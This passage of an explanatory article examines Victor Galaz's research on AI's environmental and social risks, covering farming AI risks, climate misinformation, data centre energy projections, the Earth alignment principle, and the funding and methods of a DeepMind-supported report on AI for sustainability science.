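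The researchers also looked for published data policies and found them at only 14% of the companies, even though farm sensors and location data can reveal a lot about individuals. They then counted keywords in 186 documents that set out principles for ethical or responsible AI. Words about climate, sustainability and the environment were far rarer than words about transparency, bias and accountability. This result supports Galaz's complaint that the two fields had developed separately, although a keyword count can miss documents that cover environmental damage under a general duty to avoid harm.

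### One farm, four risks

None of these counts is evidence that AI has harmed a farm or an ecosystem. The researchers inferred the four risks from other studies of farming, ecology and complex systems, and from experience with AI in areas such as policing and health care. For example, a company might develop a program that tells farmers how much fertiliser to use, train it on data from large, sensor-filled grain farms, and then sell it in a poorer country where most farms cover a few hectares.

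**Algorithmic bias and allocative harms.** The program has learned little about small farms, so its advice may be wrong for them. Galaz and colleagues distinguished bias in the training data from bias that appears when someone moves a sound model to a new setting. They cited forest and carbon models built in Australia that caused controversy when transferred to Indonesia. Farmers can also misread good advice. Many users of precision equipment put extra nitrogen on the poorest parts of their fields in the hope of better yields. An allocative harm occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. In the example, a bank would cause such harm if it used the program's faulty yield forecasts to refuse loans to small farmers.

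**Unequal access and benefits.** Even if the company corrects the program, small farms may benefit less. If the equipment costs $5,000, a farm of 1,000 hectares pays $5 per hectare and a farm of two hectares pays $2,500 per hectare. Large farms can also save more on labour. Cheaper equipment would help, but even with equal access, the company could use the data it collects to charge some farmers more or lock them into bad contracts. This outcome is not inevitable. Galaz has described free advice that small farmers can get by mobile phone, and insurance that pays out automatically when a sensor records too much heat.

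**Cascading failures and external disruptions.** The program runs on distant computers, so a bad update or a broken connection at planting time could affect every farm that uses it, and then the food supply. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" because they arise from the way parts of a complex system interact, even when people manage each part properly. An attacker could cause the same disruption on purpose. The discussion paper's real example is evidence that farm algorithms are worth stealing, but it did not involve a failed harvest. In 2019 American prosecutors charged a man who had worked at Monsanto with economic espionage after officials caught him at an airport with copies of the company's "Nutrient Optimizer" software.

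**Trade-offs between efficiency and resilience.** Even an accurate, cheap and secure AI program could make farms less resilient. Farmers who follow its advice may concentrate on the most profitable crop and merge their fields to suit the machines. Yields would rise, but a drought or a new pest would do more damage because there would be fewer other crops and wild species to fall back on. Knowledge that families built up over generations may also disappear. Ecologists have documented this pattern in industrial farming for decades. The researchers inferred that AI could speed it up, but they had no data on farms before and after adopting AI.

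Reducing one risk can worsen another. If a government gives every small farmer the same program, access becomes more equal, but more farms depend on the same software and may grow the same crop. Researchers would need to know how many farms share a supplier, a model or a cloud service to judge how serious this is, and the survey did not measure that.

The team also found existing rules poorly suited to the problem. Technical standards mostly covered how organisations should manage known risks, and proposed laws focused on harm to individual consumers. The team recommended a flexible mix of public regulation and self-regulation but did not specify who would do what.

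Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) take the question further in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They distinguish between the failure of a single widely used model, the simultaneous failure of several similar models, and failures that arise when AI becomes part of a platform or an institution. They criticise the European Union's AI Act because it presumes systemic risk mainly in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A modest fertiliser program would fall far below that threshold, even if half a country's farms relied on it. Hacker and colleagues also use environmental effects as one of three tests of the law, which brings the environment into a debate where Galaz found it largely missing.

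### Misinformation about the climate and food

The discussion paper included misinformation as a fifth risk, in addition to the four in the journal article. Misinformation belongs to the same line of work because a society that cannot agree on what is happening to its environment will struggle to respond to any warning.

In a 2019 article in *The Lancet*, Galaz, Daume and David Garcia had examined one such dispute. Garcia, a specialist in online behaviour, also worked on the 2021 article. The EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of scientists, had proposed a mostly plant-based diet meant to be good for people and the planet, and opponents organised on Twitter under the hashtag "yes2meat". Twitter activity can show how opponents organise, but it is a poor guide to what the wider public thinks or eats.

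There was even less evidence about AI's part in such campaigns. In the discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues cited early reports of automated accounts that attacked the climate activist Greta Thunberg and spread conspiracy theories during Australia's 2019 bushfires. They advised readers to treat these reports with care and said researchers did not understand well how much AI had increased climate misinformation.

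Generative AI, which can produce convincing text and images on request, made the question more urgent. In 2023 Galaz and colleagues published a brief for that year's Nobel Prize Summit, *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation*. They warned about the combination of recommendation algorithms that decide what people see, automated accounts that spread misinformation, and AI that produces it cheaply. The brief drew on existing research and did not measure the size of the problem, so the "perfect storm" was a forecast.

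Parts of the forecast have since gained support. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, reports that generative AI has lowered the cost of producing false content, and cites research in which chatbots gave people wrong information about the climate without anyone intending it. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) cites evidence that people often cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing, and that false stories written by AI tend to be more emotional and detailed. But it also describes language models that debunk false claims and systems that detect them. Lower production costs do not show how many people will see a false claim, believe it or change their behaviour because of it. Measuring that would take experiments and long-term surveys as well as counts of posts.

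## A critical book on AI and a report with Google DeepMind

In the winter of 2024–25 Galaz had two AI projects under way. One was *Dark Machines* (Galaz, 2025), a book on how AI and digital technology are changing the planet, which Routledge published on 16 December 2024 with a copyright date of 2025. The other was *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a report on how AI could help sustainability research. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplied money and staff for the report. The book warns against expecting AI to rescue the planet, while the report calls AI an opportunity the world must not miss.

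### Why Galaz distrusts "AI for Good"

According to the publisher's description on Campusbokhandeln's *Dark Machines* page, technology companies, think tanks and policy-makers increasingly promote "AI for Good" or "AI for the Planet". The description calls the assumption behind these slogans, that new technology and environmental change will somehow combine to benefit everyone, "naïve and dangerous". In the Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025), Galaz said he had found the discussion of AI and sustainability "highly simplistic" because it overlooked power, politics and the complexity of the living planet. For example, software that finds fish more efficiently may save fuel or deplete fish stocks faster, depending on who owns the boats and what limits the catch.

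AI could speed up discrimination because an organisation can use it to apply one flawed judgement to many people at once. Relief programmes that rely on mobile phone data could also miss the people who most need help. Such data can help governments map poverty and malnutrition, but Galaz and two co-authors point out in the report's chapter on risks that the most disadvantaged people tend to appear in it least.

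The book also returns to the climate misinformation that Galaz had warned about in 2023, and another chapter is about emotions. In a short text for the report, he explained that recommendation algorithms often favour posts that make people hopeful, outraged or afraid. Such posts helped the youth movement Fridays for Future grow, but they can also spread anxiety and deepen social divisions, so he thinks their overall effect is hard to predict.

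The ecological damage begins with the equipment. *When AI meets the climate crisis*, the Nobel Prize Museum's announcement of a public event with Galaz, asks why people should think of digitisation as a "mine" rather than a "cloud". Servers and chips take minerals to make, and electricity and water to run. Discarded equipment can release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water.

Galaz accepts that engineers can reduce some of this harm with energy-efficient AI, better recommendation systems and misinformation filters. But he told the Beijer Institute that self-regulation will not be enough, and that laws and economic pressure will have to make AI companies track and reduce their environmental damage and emissions. This position is firmer than the Biosphere Code's, which relied on goodwill. One reason to require these changes by law is the free-rider problem, which he had studied among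 states. A company that pays to cut its footprint may lose business to one that does not, unless the law binds both. Galaz did not say in the interview which laws or taxes he wanted.

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Galaz discussed it on Cities 1.5, a podcast from University of Toronto Press.

### The energy projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has since published figures that support his concern about electricity. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the agency projected in November 2026 that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their 2025 use at 485 terawatt-hours. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by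 2030*, reports that the agency expects emissions to grow by 70%, mainly because of AI, though more slowly than electricity use.

If both projections start from 2025, electricity use grows by about 106% and the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity falls by roughly a sixth (1.70 ÷ 2.06 ≈ 0.83), so total emissions still rise by about 70%.

These figures cover all data centres, including those with little connection to AI. The IEA's slightly lower projection of 950 terawatt-hours put their share of the world's electricity in 2030 at only about 3%. AI could in principle save more than that elsewhere, for instance by helping grids use more wind power. However, Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of global energy demand. Many of the savings still depend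 on reforms, while data centres' electricity use is already growing.

### The Earth alignment principle

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025), a short article in *Nature Sustainability*, looks beyond data centres to AI's effects on the whole economy. Four of its eleven authors conceived and wrote it, including Owen Gaffney of Nobel Prize Outreach and Amy Luers of Microsoft. Galaz, another of the authors, helped to revise and review the text. The article came out of a workshop that the US National Academy of Sciences, Nobel Prize Outreach and Microsoft organised after a Nobel Prize Summit in 2023.

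In AI research, "alignment" usually means making AI systems reliably pursue goals that benefit humanity. Earth alignment means developing, deploying and using AI in ways that promote the stability of the planet and people's care for it. The authors distinguish this from the precautionary principle and from "do no harm", because it also calls on people to use AI actively, for example to cut emissions or restore biodiversity. A system can be anywhere between strongly aligned and strongly misaligned. Strong alignment has three criteria:

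- **Production and consumption.** AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
- **Access and power.** People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not become concentrated.
- **Trust.** AI should support social cohesion and reliable information, because divided societies find it harder to make long-term decisions.

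The first criterion is difficult to meet because of the Jevons paradox: when a technology makes something cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) gives the example of smarter logistics. Suppose AI cuts the emissions from each delivery by a share r, while the number of deliveries grows by a share g. The new total, as a multiple of the old one, is

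(1 − r) × (1 + g)

If emissions per delivery fall by a fraction r, total emissions fall only if deliveries grow by less than r ÷ (1 − r). Growth of 25% in deliveries therefore cancels out a 20% saving per delivery. Only growth caused by the savings counts as a rebound, and Gaffney and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect for AI. They give self-driving cars as a possible example, because empty trips and longer commutes could add to congestion.

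They want governments to consider classing AI systems as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if they could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. Mandatory environmental reporting would cover business models as well as electricity use. Companies would have to ask whether a product that depends on advertising, and therefore on people buying more, is compatible with lower emissions. Investors would make Earth alignment one of their criteria.

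The risk categories would be hard to apply. The same route-planning software could save fuel at one company and help another sell far more goods, so a regulator would have to judge how each program is used rather than the program itself. The criteria can also conflict, because wider access to AI tools means more computing. The authors call for ways to enforce the principle but do not design any.

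In May 2025, Galaz told the Centre that AI without a clear direction would continue to "erode climate ambitions, social trust and the fabric of life". He also called responsible uses "intriguing opportunities" for sustainability science, but said the benefits depended on more transparency, oversight and regulation. He also writes for Svenska Dagbladet, but his best-documented remarks on AI come from interviews and press releases, mostly from 2025.

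There is no clear public record of what Galaz thinks about people losing control of AI or about AI causing human extinction. The closest passage in this work is a remark in the Earth alignment article that AI might learn to improve itself. The article's concern is that this could feed a rapid cycle of innovation, production and consumption. The remark doesn't show whether he shares or rejects the larger fear.

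### How the team made *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises*, the Centre and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research released the report in Brussels on 5 November 2025. Galaz edited it with Maria Schewenius, a PhD candidate at the Centre and the Beijer Institute.

The main partner at Potsdam was Jonathan Donges, deputy lead of its Earth Resilience Science Unit, who thinks scientists can use AI to detect feedbacks and tipping points they could not see before. Drew Purves, who leads work on nature at Google DeepMind, and his colleague Claudia van der Salm helped write the chapter on types of AI. Timon McPhearson, Christopher Kennedy and Ahmed Mustafa came from the Urban Systems Lab at New York University. The lab's ClimateIQ project combines physical models with neural networks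 (programs that learn patterns from data) to project climate risks within cities.

The editors first chose eight issue areas. In mid-January 2025, more than 20 scientists from fields including ecology, social science and computer science met in Stockholm for two days to discuss them. Specialists then wrote and revised the chapters until August. The table lists one use of AI for each area.

| Issue area | Example of what AI can do |
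|---|---|
| Preparing for a Future of Interconnected Shocks | Find reports of drought damage in two decades of German newspapers |
| Understanding a Complex Earth System | Look for signs of tipping points |
| Stewarding Our Blue Planet | Support the management of protected areas at sea |
| Securing Freshwater for All | Monitor water resources |
| Enhancing Nature's Contributions to People | Identify species |
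| Prospering on an Urban Planet | Map flood and heat risks within a city |
| Improving Sustainability Science Communication | Answer questions about the UN climate panel's reports |
| Collective Decisions for a Planet Under Pressure | Mediate between people with different views |

To find out how much researchers already used AI, the team searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific work, for articles from 2020 to 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 21,648. They checked the titles and abstracts of the 1,670 most cited articles by hand and used Rayyan, an AI screening tool, for the other 19,978. Rayyan flagged 7,679 as likely to be relevant. Adding the articles the team had selected by hand brought the total to 8,504, which the report rounds to "8,500 publications".

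The team then used a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, to extract the names of AI methods from the abstracts. This let them sort 5,603 of the roughly 8,500 articles by generation of AI. The report's figure leaves out the other 2,901, perhaps because their abstracts did not name a method clearly enough.

Of the 5,603, 2,381 used classical machine learning, statistical methods that can run on ordinary processors. Another 2,163 used neural networks trained for a single task, such as recognising species in photographs. Only 1,059, or 19%, used the newest generation of AI, which includes chatbots and large general-purpose models. Most of the research in the report therefore has little in common with the best-known AI products. Because the survey ends in 2024, it will understate how many scientists use those products now.

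When the team checked 100 articles by hand, they agreed with the model's classification of 88. At that error rate, about 670 of the articles in the figure would be in the wrong group. The broad pattern would still hold, but the number of misclassified articles would be larger than the gap of 218 between the first two generations. The screening is a bigger concern, because about 90% of the 8,504 articles were included on the recommendation of Rayyan, a commercial tool whose decision process the team could not inspect. The team also did not assess the quality of the studies, so the survey measures how often scientists use AI, not how well it works.

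### What the experts found

To assess quality, the editors asked the report's authors to grade each issue area from 1 to 5 on its data, the performance of its AI models and how easily non-experts could use the tools. Between 15 and 23 of them graded each area. By these grades, research on the Earth system, fresh water, cities and science communication was the most mature. Science communication also scored well for ease of use, while tools for studying shocks and the Earth system were hard for local communities and campaign groups to use.

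Collective decisions, the area closest to Galaz's own discipline, scored lowest on both data and model performance. His earlier work had identified getting countries and groups to cooperate as the hardest problem. Researchers can use AI to simulate negotiations or summarise national climate pledges, but the chapter on collective decisions, which Galaz co-wrote, concludes that good tools do not guarantee good outcomes, because disputes over values and unequal burdens also cause political deadlock.

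The grades varied widely and are the opinions of the people who wrote the report. Galaz and colleagues urge caution in using the grades and want future assessments to include more experts from poorer countries. They also acknowledge that choosing other issue areas or authors might have changed the results.

The literature survey showed a similar imbalance. The United States appeared 2,548 times as a place of study or an author's base, and China 2,286 times. Niger, whose population may double by 2054, and the low-lying island state of Tuvalu did not appear. Yet both are likely to go through some of the largest changes the report discusses.

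The report's main conclusion is nevertheless that AI has "vast potential" for sustainability research and that breakthroughs are within reach. Its recommendations include more money for interdisciplinary research, access to computing for scientists in poorer countries, and AI that supports human expertise instead of replacing it. The report also recommends binding government measures, under which public agencies would require companies to use only renewable energy and assess their environmental impact, set standards for water use, and make producers responsible for discarded hardware.

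### Funding and declared interests

Google DeepMind paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance, and the report's design and layout. Additional funding came from the Beijer Institute and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, through ClimateIQ. Galaz declares that he receives financial support from Google.org and has consulted for Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Milkywire, which helps businesses fund environmental projects, on the "AI for Climate Resilience" programme. He also acknowledges funding from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation and the Beijer Institute. In the Earth alignment article, he had declared part-time funding from Google.org and past funding from Google DeepMind.

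DeepMind contributed staff as well as money. Van der Salm co-wrote the chapter on types of AI, worked with Galaz and others on the summary, conclusions and recommendations, and used Google's Gemini model to provide input to the summary. Another DeepMind employee, Elinor Kruse, helped review that chapter and the final version of the report. All of this is in the full report, but the funding note on the Centre's launch page lists only the Beijer Institute and Google.org. The page's author list leaves out Purves and van der Salm, although the page quotes Purves and mentions his chapters.

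### Whether the book and the report conflict

Galaz probably did not change his mind between the two works. The report's editors began choosing issue areas in November 2024, before the book came out, and he repeated the book's criticisms in August 2025, when the report was nearly finished. His optimism also predates both works. He argued in a 2020 article for The Conversation that AI could tackle the climate emergency "if developed responsibly", according to Stockholm University. In *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution Serve Sustainability?*, Galaz (2021) saw AI's promise in helping people care for the biosphere rather than in optimising systems.

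The two works are consistent if using AI for research is a special case. A scientist who uses a modest program to identify species has different aims, and a far smaller footprint, than a company that sells advertising or builds data centres for millions of customers. The report limits its claims to AI as a research method, cites *Dark Machines* on rebound effects and, like the book, calls for legal measures. The chapter that DeepMind's staff helped write advises scientists to use AI only where the likely benefits outweigh the environmental harm, and to keep older methods where they work.

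But research is hard to separate from industry, because scientists who adopt the newest models often depend on large companies for the models and the computing power. Their success can also help those companies present AI as good for the planet. For example, the chapter on types of AI credits DeepMind's own system for cooling Google's data centres with large energy savings and a smaller carbon footprint. It does not address whether cheaper cooling encourages the company to build more data centres, a question a reader of *Dark Machines* would ask.

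The report is also more optimistic than its evidence supports. A count of articles and the authors' grades can identify promising fields, but they cannot establish that breakthroughs are near or that the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks. Nothing in the report shows that DeepMind altered a conclusion, and the recommendations to governments would impose real obligations on DeepMind's parent company. Still, DeepMind staff helped with the summary and recommendations, which busy readers are most likely to see. An independent team could test the optimistic conclusion by comparing the results and energy use of AI with those of older methods in a sample of the 8,504 studies.
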